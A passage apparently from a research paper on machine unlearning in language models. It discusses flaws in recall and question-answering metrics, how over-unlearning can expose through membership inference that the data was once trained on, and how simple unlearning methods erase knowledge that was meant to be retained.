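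The question score measures verbatim recall as well as knowledge. One question asks what Aunt Petunia tells her son, and the expected answer is a line of dialogue from the book. ROUGE-L also gives a low score to a correct answer in different words. A better test would accept paraphrases and avoid questions whose answers are quotations.

Unlearning should not aim for a recitation score of zero. A control model that has never seen an article still scores 20.8 for reciting it, because any two news reports share some words. After unlearning, the score was only 1.2, which is unnaturally low and can suggest that the model was once trained on the article. The membership test distinguished the supposedly forgotten articles from unseen ones with a score of about 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing. A hospital that used this method to remove a patient's record could reveal that it once had the record.

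Some methods erased both the wording and the knowledge. The simplest trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely. A model trained this way scored zero on both tests for the news articles, but it also scored zero on questions about the articles it was supposed to retain.
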